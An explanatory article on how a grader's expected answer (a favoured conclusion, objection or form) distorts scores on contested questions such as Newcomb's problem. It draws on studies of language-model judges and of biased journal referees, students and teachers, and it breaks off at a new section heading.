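# How Graders' Expected Answers Distort Scores on Contested Questions

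## Grading answers that nobody can check

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree, with no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for settling it. Whether humans have free will is one example. People often grade answers to such questions. Teachers mark philosophy essays, journal referees recommend accepting or rejecting papers, and AI developers use language models to score other language models' arguments. A language model that scores or compares responses is a model judge.

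None of these graders has an answer key that everyone would accept, but most have an expected answer, meaning a conclusion, objection or form of answer that they have in mind before they read the response. They risk rewarding conformity, which is the degree to which a response matches the expected answer, whatever its merit. This does no harm in a spelling test, where the expected answer is the right one. But a grader marking an essay on free will can reward conformity while sincerely believing that the essay was well reasoned, and there is no key to reveal the mistake. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says this matters outside the classroom because AI training requires reliable feedback, and much of the work of reducing risks from advanced AI depends on questions whose answers can't practically be verified, where people have to rely on argument.

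### Newcomb's problem

One example of a contested question is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets two boxes before a player. One box is open and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and it holds $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, or nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The being has already made its prediction and placed the money when the player chooses. Should the player take only the closed box or both?

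One-boxers point to the expected payoff. If the being is right with probability p, taking only the closed box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. With p = 0.99 that comes to $990,000 against $11,000, and taking one box is better for any p above 0.5005. Two-boxers reply that the choice can no longer change what the closed box holds. Whether it holds $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, which philosophers call a dominance argument. The two camps disagree about whether a choice should be judged by what it indicates about the closed box or only by what it causes. Playing the game for real would not settle this, because most two-boxers already accept that one-boxers would win more money. They say the being has simply chosen to reward an irrational choice.

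Nozick tried Newcomb's problem on friends and students and found them almost evenly split, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes*, 2002). When Martin Gardner presented it in *Scientific American* in 1973, the readers who wrote in favoured taking one box by about 5 to 2.

Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers around the world for their views on 100 questions. On Newcomb's problem, PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give 31% for one box, 39% for two and 31% for some other answer, which includes the undecided. These percentages cover 1,071 respondents; another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists are far less divided. According to the blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists who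 answered would take two boxes and 21% would take one. The post calls these specialists "astonishingly wrong", so the question is still disputed despite the large majority among experts.

Other old disputes look similar. Philosophers split 38% to 42% on whether abstract objects such as numbers exist, and 41% to 39% on whether moral judgements motivate by themselves. They agree much more on some other questions, with about 80% accepting that there is an external world and that we can know about it. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) also compared the answers of people who took both the 2009 and the 2020 survey, and most positions gained or lost less than 2 percentage points. They read this as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. These are net changes, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. The sample is also limited,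 since only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers they approached completed the survey. Still, a grader's view on such a question is probably fairly stable, and the grader brings the same view to every script.

A question can be hard without being contested. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines conceptual questions as those that have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for answering them, but on which debate can make progress. It excludes mathematical problems because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle them. A single topic can include both checkable and contested questions. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the 0.5005 threshold above, but whether to act on it is contested. DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, also separates the two kinds. According to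 Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and count towards a model's score. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and don't count.

Most graders cannot leave out the contested part, because the essay is about it. They can try to grade the argument and ignore its conclusion, and Cooper and colleagues hold that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions. But an expected answer can interfere with this in more than one way.

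### Conclusions, objections and forms

The simplest kind of expected answer is a conclusion the grader already favours. A convinced two-boxer on Newcomb's problem, for example, might find the reasoning in an essay for one-boxing thin. Language models can have leanings too. The blog post *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* put the survey's main questions to several models and asked how they would answer if they had opinions. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose one box, and Gemini 1.5 chose two. Those models are long out of date, and a stated preference does not prove that a model grades by it, but a model judge may not be neutral.

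A grader with no stake in the conclusion may still look for a standard objection. Someone marking essays in favour of one-boxing, for example, might mark down an essay that leaves the dominance argument unanswered but handles a less familiar difficulty well. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a similar case from law, an answer from a Thai bar exam that three human examiners scored 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0. The harshest examiner accepted the direction of the final answer but gave minimal credit because the candidate had left out Section 1023/1, "the decisive provision". The examiner who gave 7.0 commented that the section was implicit though not named, and took off far less for it. Three model judges gave the answer between 5.5 and 6.0. The 1.0 may be defensible, since a statute can decide a legal case, but no objection to free will has that standing,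 so a grader who requires a particular one is doing so out of habit.

Graders can also favour a particular form, such as balance between the sides, a cautious tone, a hedge in the last paragraph, or length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recounts the finding of Zheng and colleagues in 2023 that model judges favour longer responses even when these are less clear or less accurate than shorter ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this by adding a fixed string of harmless padding to responses. The measured bias was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and still roughly 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. On a contested question, a preference for balance may do more damage than a preference for length, because an essay that argues hard for one side can be excellent but will never look balanced.

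Leniency is a separate fault, in which a grader gives higher scores whatever the response says. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found it in model judges that scored single responses with nothing to compare them to. Most responses look strong in isolation, so the ratings bunched at the high end. That makes the scores less informative, and it matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. But adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how the responses rank.

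Leniency and conformity affect pointwise and pairwise judging differently. Pointwise judging scores each response alone, while pairwise judging picks the better of two. A grader who would add half a mark to everything picks the same winner as a strict one, so leniency doesn't affect pairwise judging. Conformity still does, because one response usually matches the expected answer better than the other. The wording of the task may even encourage it. A prompt in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) has a model compare two responses on "overall quality, helpfulness, correctness, and completeness" and return A, B or tie. If a judge used this prompt on essays about Newcomb's problem, it would have to assess "correctness" without a known correct answer, and the nearest substitute would be its own leaning.

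### Agreement and validity

Standard tools for preventing unfair marking include rubrics, reference answers and adjudication. A rubric lists the criteria for earning or losing marks. A reference answer is a written answer that graders compare responses against. Adjudication settles differences between graders, for example through discussion, a further grader or a vote. Any of these can introduce an expected answer of its own. If a rubric gives two marks for discussing the dominance argument, every grader who uses it must withhold those marks from an answer that doesn't raise that objection.

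The usual evidence that such tools work is inter-rater agreement, which is how closely independent graders' scores match. Raw agreement flatters graders, because two people who passed essays by tossing coins would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them awards each mark. Suppose graders A and B each pass or fail the same 100 essays:

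| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 essays, so pₒ = 0.70. By chance, both would pass 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the essays and both would fail 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so pₑ = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

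A score is valid if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure, and no value of kappa guarantees that. If half of the 100 essays argue for one box and half for two, and both graders pass exactly the two-box essays, kappa is 1 even though the marks carry no information about how well anyone reasoned.

Researchers who test model judges still often rely on agreement. They collect several human ratings of each item, merge them into a single "gold label", and count a judge as good if it matches the labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) objects that there may be no gold label when raters disagree on principle, and shows that the usual procedure can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the one an alternative procedure would pick. For Newcomb's problem, merging the ratings by majority would make the larger camp's view the standard and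 count the smaller camp's view as an error.

### How the worse answer wins

A toy formula makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose a grader's score is

score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × conformity

with quality and conformity both running from 0 to 1. The weights are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. A response with quality 0.9 and conformity 0.2 gets 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. A response with quality 0.5 and conformity 0.9 gets 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66. The worse response wins.

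The weight on conformity needed to reverse the ranking depends on the pair. For these two responses, the order flips once the weight passes 4/11, or about 0.36. At a weight of 0.3, the better response still scores higher, 0.69 to 0.62. So a modest bias will often leave the ranking of very unequal essays unchanged and do more harm among essays of similar quality, where a small bonus can change the order.

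A second and third grader with the same weights and the same expected answer would also give 0.62 and 0.66. Their perfect agreement cannot reveal the error, because they all make the same one. Real model judges can share errors in a similar way. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked the outputs of other models for validity, and every one of the 14 missed 26% of the invalid cases. The researchers could see the shared mistake because they knew which cases were invalid. Nobody has that knowledge on a contested question, so 14 matching verdicts would look like strong confirmation.

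Choosing better-qualified graders may not help. If 39% of philosophers are two-boxers, three philosophers drawn at random will all be two-boxers about 6% of the time (0.39³). For three decision theorists, at 73%, the chance is about 39%. Counting panels of three one-boxers as well, the chance of a unanimous panel is about 9% for philosophers at large and 40% for decision theorists. The specialists surely know the arguments better, and they may well be right about the boxes. But a panel of them is more than four times as likely to share a favoured conclusion, and its agreement would then be weaker evidence about the essays.

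### What an experiment has to do

One way to detect the distortion is to compare scores for essays of equal quality that reach different conclusions. Under the toy formula, two essays of quality 0.7 with conformity 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.78 and 0.50, and the whole gap of 0.28 comes from conformity. Keeping quality equal is difficult. If an essay argues for taking one box and the experimenter changes only its last line to recommend taking two, its argument no longer supports its conclusion, and a grader should mark it down. The experimenter needs either reasoning that supports both conclusions equally well or pairs of essays that readers from both camps have already rated as equal in quality.

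Even then, the grader has a defence. A wrong conclusion is evidence of a flaw somewhere in the argument, as in mathematics, so a grader confident that two-boxing is right may reasonably suspect an essay that concludes otherwise. This is a fair point about one grader, which is why the other design is useful. In that design, researchers find graders with opposite views, establish those views before marking starts, and have everyone score the same essays. If a second grader uses the same weights but expects the opposite conclusion, conformity of 0.2 becomes 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.1.

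| Response | Quality | First grader | Second grader | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Worse | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The graders' disagreement reveals a bias that was hidden when they agreed. One-boxing and two-boxing cannot both be correct, so if each grader gives extra marks to their own side, at least one of them is rewarding a mistake. A grader's leniency does not affect this result if the experimenter compares the two responses within each grader's own marks. A generous second grader might give 0.96 and 0.44, and the difference would still be 0.52. In this example, averaging the graders' marks also restores the correct order of the responses, but only because their biases are equal and opposite, which will seldom be true of real graders.

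Graders who disagree about the conclusion can still share other expectations about the answer. A one-boxer and a two-boxer may both want the essay to discuss the dominance argument, and both may prefer a cautious last paragraph. If so, their scores will match where both are unfair. To detect this shared bias, the experimenter has to hold the conclusion and the quality of the reasoning constant and change only which objection the essay answers, or only its form, as the padding test does for length.

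## Reviewers and teachers marking work they disagree with

### Same methods, opposite results

Psychologists looked for this kind of bias in journal referees as early as the 1970s. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short paper to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist methods. The paper reported an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity spoils their interest in it once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism thought it did, but almost all behaviourists, who favoured rewards in the classroom, denied it, so it was fairly clear that these referees would expect the experiment to find no such effect.

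In the fictitious experiment, preschool children had solved puzzles, some of them for toy prizes, and researchers had checked weeks later how keen they still were. Every referee got the same introduction and the same methods section, which an associate editor of the journal had judged acceptable. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view. Another saw the same figure with two curves relabelled so that the results contradicted that view. A third group saw no results and believed that the editor would judge the results separately. Mahoney scored the ratings from 0 to 6.

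| Mean rating | Supporting results | Contradicting results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

All three groups thought the topic relevant, but referees rated the identical methods 1.8 points lower when the results contradicted their views. That is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect by the usual conventions of psychology. The typical recommendation fell from acceptance with moderate revisions to major revisions or rejection. The groups were small, with 12 referees seeing the supporting results and 14 the contradicting ones, and the difference in methodology ratings is barely statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

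Because of a typing error, Mahoney's methods section said that eight children were divided equally into three groups, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who liked the results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who didn't like them. This suggests that referees look harder for faults in unwelcome work. If so, the bias is hard to challenge, because the faults are real and the referees are right to mention them. It is still unfair, because the same referees would have missed such faults in a paper with more welcome results.

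Two further groups complicate this account. They saw ambiguous results, followed by a discussion that interpreted them as evidence for or against behaviourism. The favourable discussion didn't help, even though the referees shared its conclusion. Both versions received low mean recommendations, 0.5 for the favourable discussion and 1.4 for the unfavourable one. Referees also noticed the typing error more often in the favourable version (7 of 13) than in the unfavourable one (4 of 14). These referees seem to have responded to the data and hardly at all to the author's opinion about it.

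Another limitation is that all the referees came from one camp, so nobody can check whether their opponents would have done the reverse. Referees may also prefer papers that find an effect. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a larger experiment by Emerson and colleagues that tested this preference. They sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial, which differed only in whether the treatment made a difference. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. This bias has nothing to do with whether a reviewer believed in the treatment. It explains less of what Mahoney found, because the results that contradicted his referees' views showed a clear effect in the opposite direction rather than no effect.

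These early effects may also be overestimates. According to Discover, the few earlier studies of similar design generally found larger effects than a later field experiment that sent dummy submissions to reviewers. The later researchers preregistered their experiment, fixing their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

### Both camps marking the same evidence

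In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested how people on both sides of the death penalty debate judged research on it. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong and consistent views, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a preference for one method could not explain the results. After reading the details and some criticisms, the students rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to +8.

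In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the original ratings next to those from their exact replication, which they ran online in 2014 with 118 people.

| How well the study was done | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
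| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |

In 1979 and again 35 years later, each camp preferred the study that agreed with it, by similar margins. Averaging the two camps' 1979 ratings gives the studies fairly close scores, −0.3 and −0.95, so neither was obviously better. Having both camps rate both studies is the crossed design that the previous section called for, and it rules out the idea that one study simply deserved its lower marks. The 1979 opponents gave even the study on their own side a negative rating, −0.3, but they rated the other one lower.

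MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, quotes written comments from two students who supported the death penalty on the comparison of neighbouring states. One praised the researchers for studying "a carefully selected group of states" when the comparison found deterrence, while the other complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states" when it found none. Either comment would look like ordinary methodological feedback on its own.

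The 1979 paper is better known for a second claim, that mixed evidence pushes supporters and opponents further apart. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Guess and Coppock reproduced those self-reports too, but argue that the design cannot establish the claim because everyone read the same mixture and there was no control group. Their larger experiment randomly varied how many reports on each side people read. Among people with moderate starting views, each report of deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each contrary report lowered it by about 0.24.

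Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues, but found polarization only when people reported how their own attitudes to capital punishment had changed. In the abstract of their 1996 paper *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao call genuine polarization "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock write that no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found polarization, although MacCoun cites one exception, a 1995 study of beliefs about the Kennedy assassination.

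The rating bias is the part that replicated, and it is what matters for grading, because a grader's job is to produce the rating. A person can learn from a study and still rate it unfairly. MacCoun adds that the rating bias is robust among people with extreme views but difficult to reproduce among people with moderate ones. The 1979 students were selected for strong views, so the gaps in the table are probably larger than a typical grader's would be.

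### Scientists and their own beliefs

Jonathan Koehler tested whether scientific training prevents this in experiments published in 1993. In the first, 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences read background material that gave them a weak or a strong belief about two fictitious issues. They then judged new studies of high or low quality. According to MacCoun, they rated studies that agreed with their belief more favourably, and the effect was larger when the belief was strong. Nobody had a career or a political identity invested in the fictitious issues, so an expectation alone was apparently enough to affect the ratings.

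Koehler's second experiment used people who did have a stake in the question. He wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics of the paranormal. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, or roughly 74 and 39 people. They judged a report of a ganzfeld experiment, a telepathy test in which a "receiver" tries to identify what a distant "sender" is looking at. Koehler varied whether the test had succeeded and how good its methods were, for instance how well the experimenters had separated the two people and whether the judges were blind to the right answer.

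Both camps gave better ratings to the results they believed in. MacCoun finds it intriguing that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, but the blog post reports p < 0.10 for that difference, which is weak evidence. Only about 39 sceptics replied, so it would be rash to conclude that they are more biased.

Koehler also collected written comments, which did not match the ratings very well. Most were negative whatever the report's quality. *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning* notes that his graduate students did not justify their lower ratings with harsher criticism. Koehler's explanation was that scientists assume a study has been done properly when they like its findings and become suspicious when they don't. Anyone who audits grading by reading the feedback may therefore miss bias, since a biased mark can come with even-handed comments.

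More recent work suggests that experts judge research better but are also more biased by their beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) gave hypothetical findings to undergraduates and to psychological scientists (graduate students and faculty). Only the scientists could tell when experimental results were weak, but their beliefs about the hypothesis influenced their evaluations more than the undergraduates' beliefs did. In a simpler study, *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those who had predicted correctly rated its methodology higher.

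There is at least one easy countermeasure. Lord and colleagues returned to the problem in 1984 and told some participants to consider how they would have evaluated the same study if it had produced the opposite result. MacCoun reports that this removed the effect, whereas an instruction to be unbiased did not. That makes sense if Koehler is right about suspicion. Asking people to be fair does little if they believe they already are, but imagining the opposite result makes them apply the same suspicion to both results.

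### Arguments on disputed questions

All these graders were judging empirical studies, which have methods that can be assessed separately from their results. An essay on a contested question has only its argument. Edwards (1996) extends Lord, Ross and Lepper's explanation to arguments, proposing that people accept those that fit their beliefs at face value and scrutinise those that don't. According to MacCoun, people in Edwards and Smith's experiments did examine contrary material more extensively, and those with the strongest emotional convictions did so most.

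Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann have since directly compared how much people's beliefs and an argument's quality affect their ratings of it. Hedrih (2025) describes their three experiments in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Participants stated their beliefs about eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US, and rated arguments for or against them. The good arguments offered strong statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but their agreement with an argument affected the rating roughly three times as much as its quality did.

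Asking people for their beliefs first might have suggested that those beliefs were relevant. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating any beliefs, and the results were the same.

The "three times" figure depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments, and worse ones would have produced a larger effect of quality. The researchers had checked beforehand, with 49 mostly Democratic participants, that people could tell good arguments from bad when they saw the two side by side, but in the experiments participants rated each argument on its own, which makes quality harder to notice.

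The third experiment comes closest to holding quality fixed. For each topic, the researchers took an argument whose evidence pointed in both directions and made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of it, using essentially the same sentences in a different order and with opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own politics. This is very close to the test described in the previous section, except that the reasoning supported both conclusions equally badly. The effect could be smaller with a coherent argument, and experienced graders might do better than members of an online panel. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the main effect, by the same research group.

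### When doubt is reasonable

Graders accused of bias in experiments like these can give the defence from the previous section, that a wrong conclusion suggests a flaw in the work. For example, a sensible reader would suspect a study that finds a well-tested medicine useless.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far this goes. Let s be the grader's initial probability that a study is sound, and let r be the probability that a sound study would produce the result it did. Suppose that a flawed study is equally likely to come out either way. Then

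P(sound | result) = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·0.5)

The value of r depends on the grader's confidence c that the hypothesis is true. If sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, r is 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) for a result that agrees with the hypothesis and 0.1c + 0.9(1 − c) for one that contradicts it. The following illustration uses s = 0.7.

| Grader's confidence in the hypothesis | P(sound) if the result agrees | P(sound) if it contradicts |
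|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An unbiased grader who is 95% sure should consider the contradicting study half as likely to be sound as the agreeing one. This formula predicts larger gaps for stronger beliefs, which is what Koehler found. So a gap in ratings does not by itself prove that a grader reasoned badly.

But the defence needs three things, and a contested question tends to undermine all of them. First, the grader's confidence must be justified by other evidence. The two middle rows use figures from the PhilPapers survey on Newcomb's problem, where 73% of decision theorists would take two boxes, as would 56% of philosophers at large, counting only those who chose one box or two. A poll is a crude guide to how confident anyone should be, but a grader who took the second figure seriously would have almost no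 reason to mark a one-boxing essay down for its conclusion. A grader who is 95% sure has to explain what the many informed people who disagree are missing.

The defence also holds only where work can have flaws that the grader can't see. A reader of a clinical trial can't check whether the staff recorded the data honestly, so a surprising result is a fair reason to wonder whether they did. A philosophical essay, however, has its whole argument on the page. If the conclusion is wrong, then a premise or an inference is wrong too, and the grader should be able to say which. A grader who suspects a flaw has good reason to reread the essay, but little reason to take off marks if the second reading finds nothing. The same objection applies, at least in part, to Mahoney's referees, because he asked them about methods they could read for themselves.

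Finally, the score must be one that the grader's prior belief may legitimately affect. MacCoun writes Bayes' theorem as the product of a prior belief and the diagnosticity of the evidence, which is how much the evidence should change anyone's belief. He accepts that people may have different priors, provided they estimate diagnosticity soundly, but he thinks much of the research shows that they don't. In one of his examples, students who tested positive for a fictitious enzyme deficiency were more than twice as likely to repeat the test as those who tested negative. Repeating the test could be prudent, but the students who tested positive also rated the deficiency as less serious and more common, which looks more like wishful thinking.

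MacCoun grants one other excuse, which covers decisions and not ratings. An editor has to accept or reject, and may care more about one kind of mistake. If u(FP) is the cost of accepting a false claim and u(FN) the cost of rejecting a true one, the editor should accept when the probability that the claim is true exceeds

p* = u(FP) / (u(FN) + u(FP))

If accepting a false claim is three times as bad as rejecting a true one, an editor should accept a claim only when the probability that it is true is above 0.75. Two editors who weigh these errors differently can therefore reasonably make different decisions about the same paper, but this doesn't justify rating its methods differently.

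Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) prove in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that the same evidence can move two reasonable people in opposite directions, depending on what else affects that evidence. If a test result depends only on which disease a patient has, two doctors who agree on how the test works must shift their beliefs in the same direction. But suppose high cholesterol points to disease 1 in patients with low blood sugar and to disease 2 in patients with high blood sugar. Two doctors with different beliefs about the patient's blood sugar can then take the same result as evidence for different diseases.

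They apply this to the death-penalty experiment by assuming that readers think researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that each reader thinks most experts are on the other side. A supporter of the death penalty would then discount a study that finds no deterrence, because a biased researcher would have reported that anyway, and would be impressed by a study that finds deterrence, because it went against the researcher's inclinations. An opponent would do the reverse. Each is reasoning correctly from their own assumptions. But most experts cannot be on both sides, so at least one group is starting from a false assumption, and its ratings will be wrong as a result. Even where this excuses the grader, the person whose work was marked down still has the lower mark.

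### Students' opinions and their grades

There is much less evidence that professors mark down students who disagree with them politically than there is of bias among referees. This is partly because few studies have looked at what students argued.

Woodzicka, Boudreau and Hayne (2024), in *Do professors favor liberal students?*, published in *Frontiers in Education*, showed 98 American professors a short essay with a profile of its author. Some professors saw a photograph of a young woman with pink streaks in her hair, a nose ring and a colourful crocheted top, while others saw the same woman in pearls and business clothes, with her hair in a bun. The professors judged the pink-haired student to be more liberal, by 0.6 points on a six-point scale, but did not rate her essay as significantly more or less logical. There was a hint of a difference among the 25 conservative professors, who gave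 logic ratings of 4.17 for the student with the bun and 3.56 for the pink-haired student, but the interaction was only marginal (p = 0.09).

This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small. If half the professors saw each photograph, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of about a third of a point. More importantly, the essay argued that dining halls should open 24 hours a day, which isn't an issue that particularly divides liberals and conservatives, so no professor had to grade a political opinion they opposed. The experiment tests whether professors penalise a student's apparent politics, but not how they mark a political argument.

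An earlier study by Musgrave and Rom (2015) did use political arguments. As Woodzicka and colleagues describe it, instructors rated essays that strongly supported the Republican or the Democratic Party, by students identified as Republican or Democrat, and did not generally favour their own side. Woodzicka and colleagues object that such labels make the study's purpose obvious, so instructors may try harder than usual to be fair. The objection is reasonable, and it led them to signal the student's politics more subtly, with photographs. But they also removed the political essay, which was the more informative part.

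Using real grades avoids the problem that graders may be on their best behaviour when they know they are being studied. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, in *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don’t Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading*, discusses a study of more than 7,200 undergraduates across the US. Liberal students had slightly higher grades than conservative ones, even after the researchers controlled for race, gender, socioeconomic status and SAT scores. The gap was less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

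Such a small average gap may conceal a larger one in courses that require students to express political opinions, since those opinions don't affect marks in subjects like calculus. If only one course in five required such opinions and all the bias occurred there, an overall gap of 0.1 would mean a gap of 0.5 in those courses. There might also be no bias at all, since liberal students had closer relationships with faculty and may have differed in effort or choice of courses. The figure shows that bias isn't greatly lowering conservative students' averages, but it can't establish whether bias exists or how large it is in particular courses.

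Al-Gharbi believes that bias in grading really is weak. He argues that professors dislike arguing over marks and would rather inflate them, that most undergraduates soon leave academia, and that professors attribute students' disagreement to youth. But a colleague's paper can damage the standing of the reviewer's own work, so he expects more discrimination in peer review and hiring than in coursework. This fits the contrast between Mahoney's referees and the professors above. However, the two kinds of study also differ in design, and nobody in this literature has had the same people assess both a student's essay and a colleague's paper.

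*Partisan Grading* (Bar and Zussman, 2012), another study of real grades, is often cited in this debate, although it answers a different question. It matched 59,874 grades from an elite American university to the voter registrations of the 417 professors who gave them. The 27 Republicans used more of the scale than the Democrats did. They gave 8.0% of their grades as A+, against 3.5% for Democrats, and 6.2% as C− or lower, against 4.0%. The study estimates that the student with the lowest SAT score in the sample, 700, could expect a grade 0.54 points lower from a Republican than from a Democrat, and a student with a perfect 1,600 could expect one 0.30 points higher. Republicans also gave Black students lower grades relative to White students than Democrats did.

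These results don't test whether professors reward agreement, because the data don't include what the students believed or wrote. A professor who spreads grades widely does so for left-wing and right-wing students alike. This is a difference in how graders use the scale, like leniency, and statistical methods that adjust for harsh graders address such differences. The racial difference concerns who the students were, and Bar and Zussman say that without a benchmark they cannot tell which party's professors were treating Black students unfairly. Woodzicka and colleagues still list the paper among those finding that liberal instructors do not mark conservative students down, although it did not find this and could not have.

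### A rubric and a pupil's name

The most encouraging experiment on teachers concerns race. David Quinn, an education researcher, reported it in Education Next (2021). He recruited 1,549 American teachers online and showed each of them a second-grade boy's description of his weekend. The handwritten text was 22 words long, according to The Hechinger Report. The boy's brother was called Dashawn in one version, suggesting a Black family, and Connor in the other, suggesting a white one.

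Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, with no definition of the levels. Then they rated it again with a four-point rubric that asked only how well the boy had recounted an event. The figures are the percentages of teachers who rated the writing at grade level or above on the scale, and who said on the rubric that it recounted an event with at least some detail.

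| | "Dashawn" | "Connor" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-level scale, all teachers | 30.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 |
| Rubric, all teachers | 36.4 | 37.0 | 0.6 |
| Grade-level scale, white teachers | 30.1 | 38.1 | 8.0 |
| Rubric, white teachers | 36.5 | 37.1 | 0.6 |
| Grade-level scale, female teachers | 32.1 | 39.4 | 7.3 |
| Rubric, female teachers | 33.1 | 36.1 | 3.0 |

The overall gap nearly vanished when teachers used the rubric, apparently because the grading form had changed. Teachers' measured racial attitudes did not predict how biased their grades were, so selecting teachers for their attitudes might not have helped.

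Quinn acknowledges that the rubric always came second, that it had four levels where the other scale had seven, and that everyone rated the same piece of writing. About 775 teachers saw each version, so sampling error alone puts a margin of nearly 5 percentage points on either side of each overall gap. The rubric's 0.6-point gap is therefore compatible with no bias and also with a gap as large as the original 4.7. Among female teachers, a gap of 3 points remained, though it was not statistically significant.

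Another reason not to apply Quinn's result to contested questions is that he changed the pupil's apparent identity, and the text contained no opinion for a teacher to dislike. If his rubric worked, it did so by directing teachers' attention to whether the boy had described what happened, which has no connection with race and which any two teachers could check. For an essay on free will, a grader using a rubric would have to judge whether the argument is convincing or whether it deals with the main objections, and the grader's own view can influence either judgment.

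Schools can also hide a pupil's name, which removes the clue unless the text gives it away. Mahoney similarly proposed that referees judge a study's relevance and methods before seeing its results. That is feasible because an experimenter can describe the methods without revealing what happened. But an essay that argues for one-boxing reveals its conclusion in almost every paragraph, so a marker who saw only the neutral paragraphs would have no argument to mark.

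## Experts rating critiques of philosophical arguments

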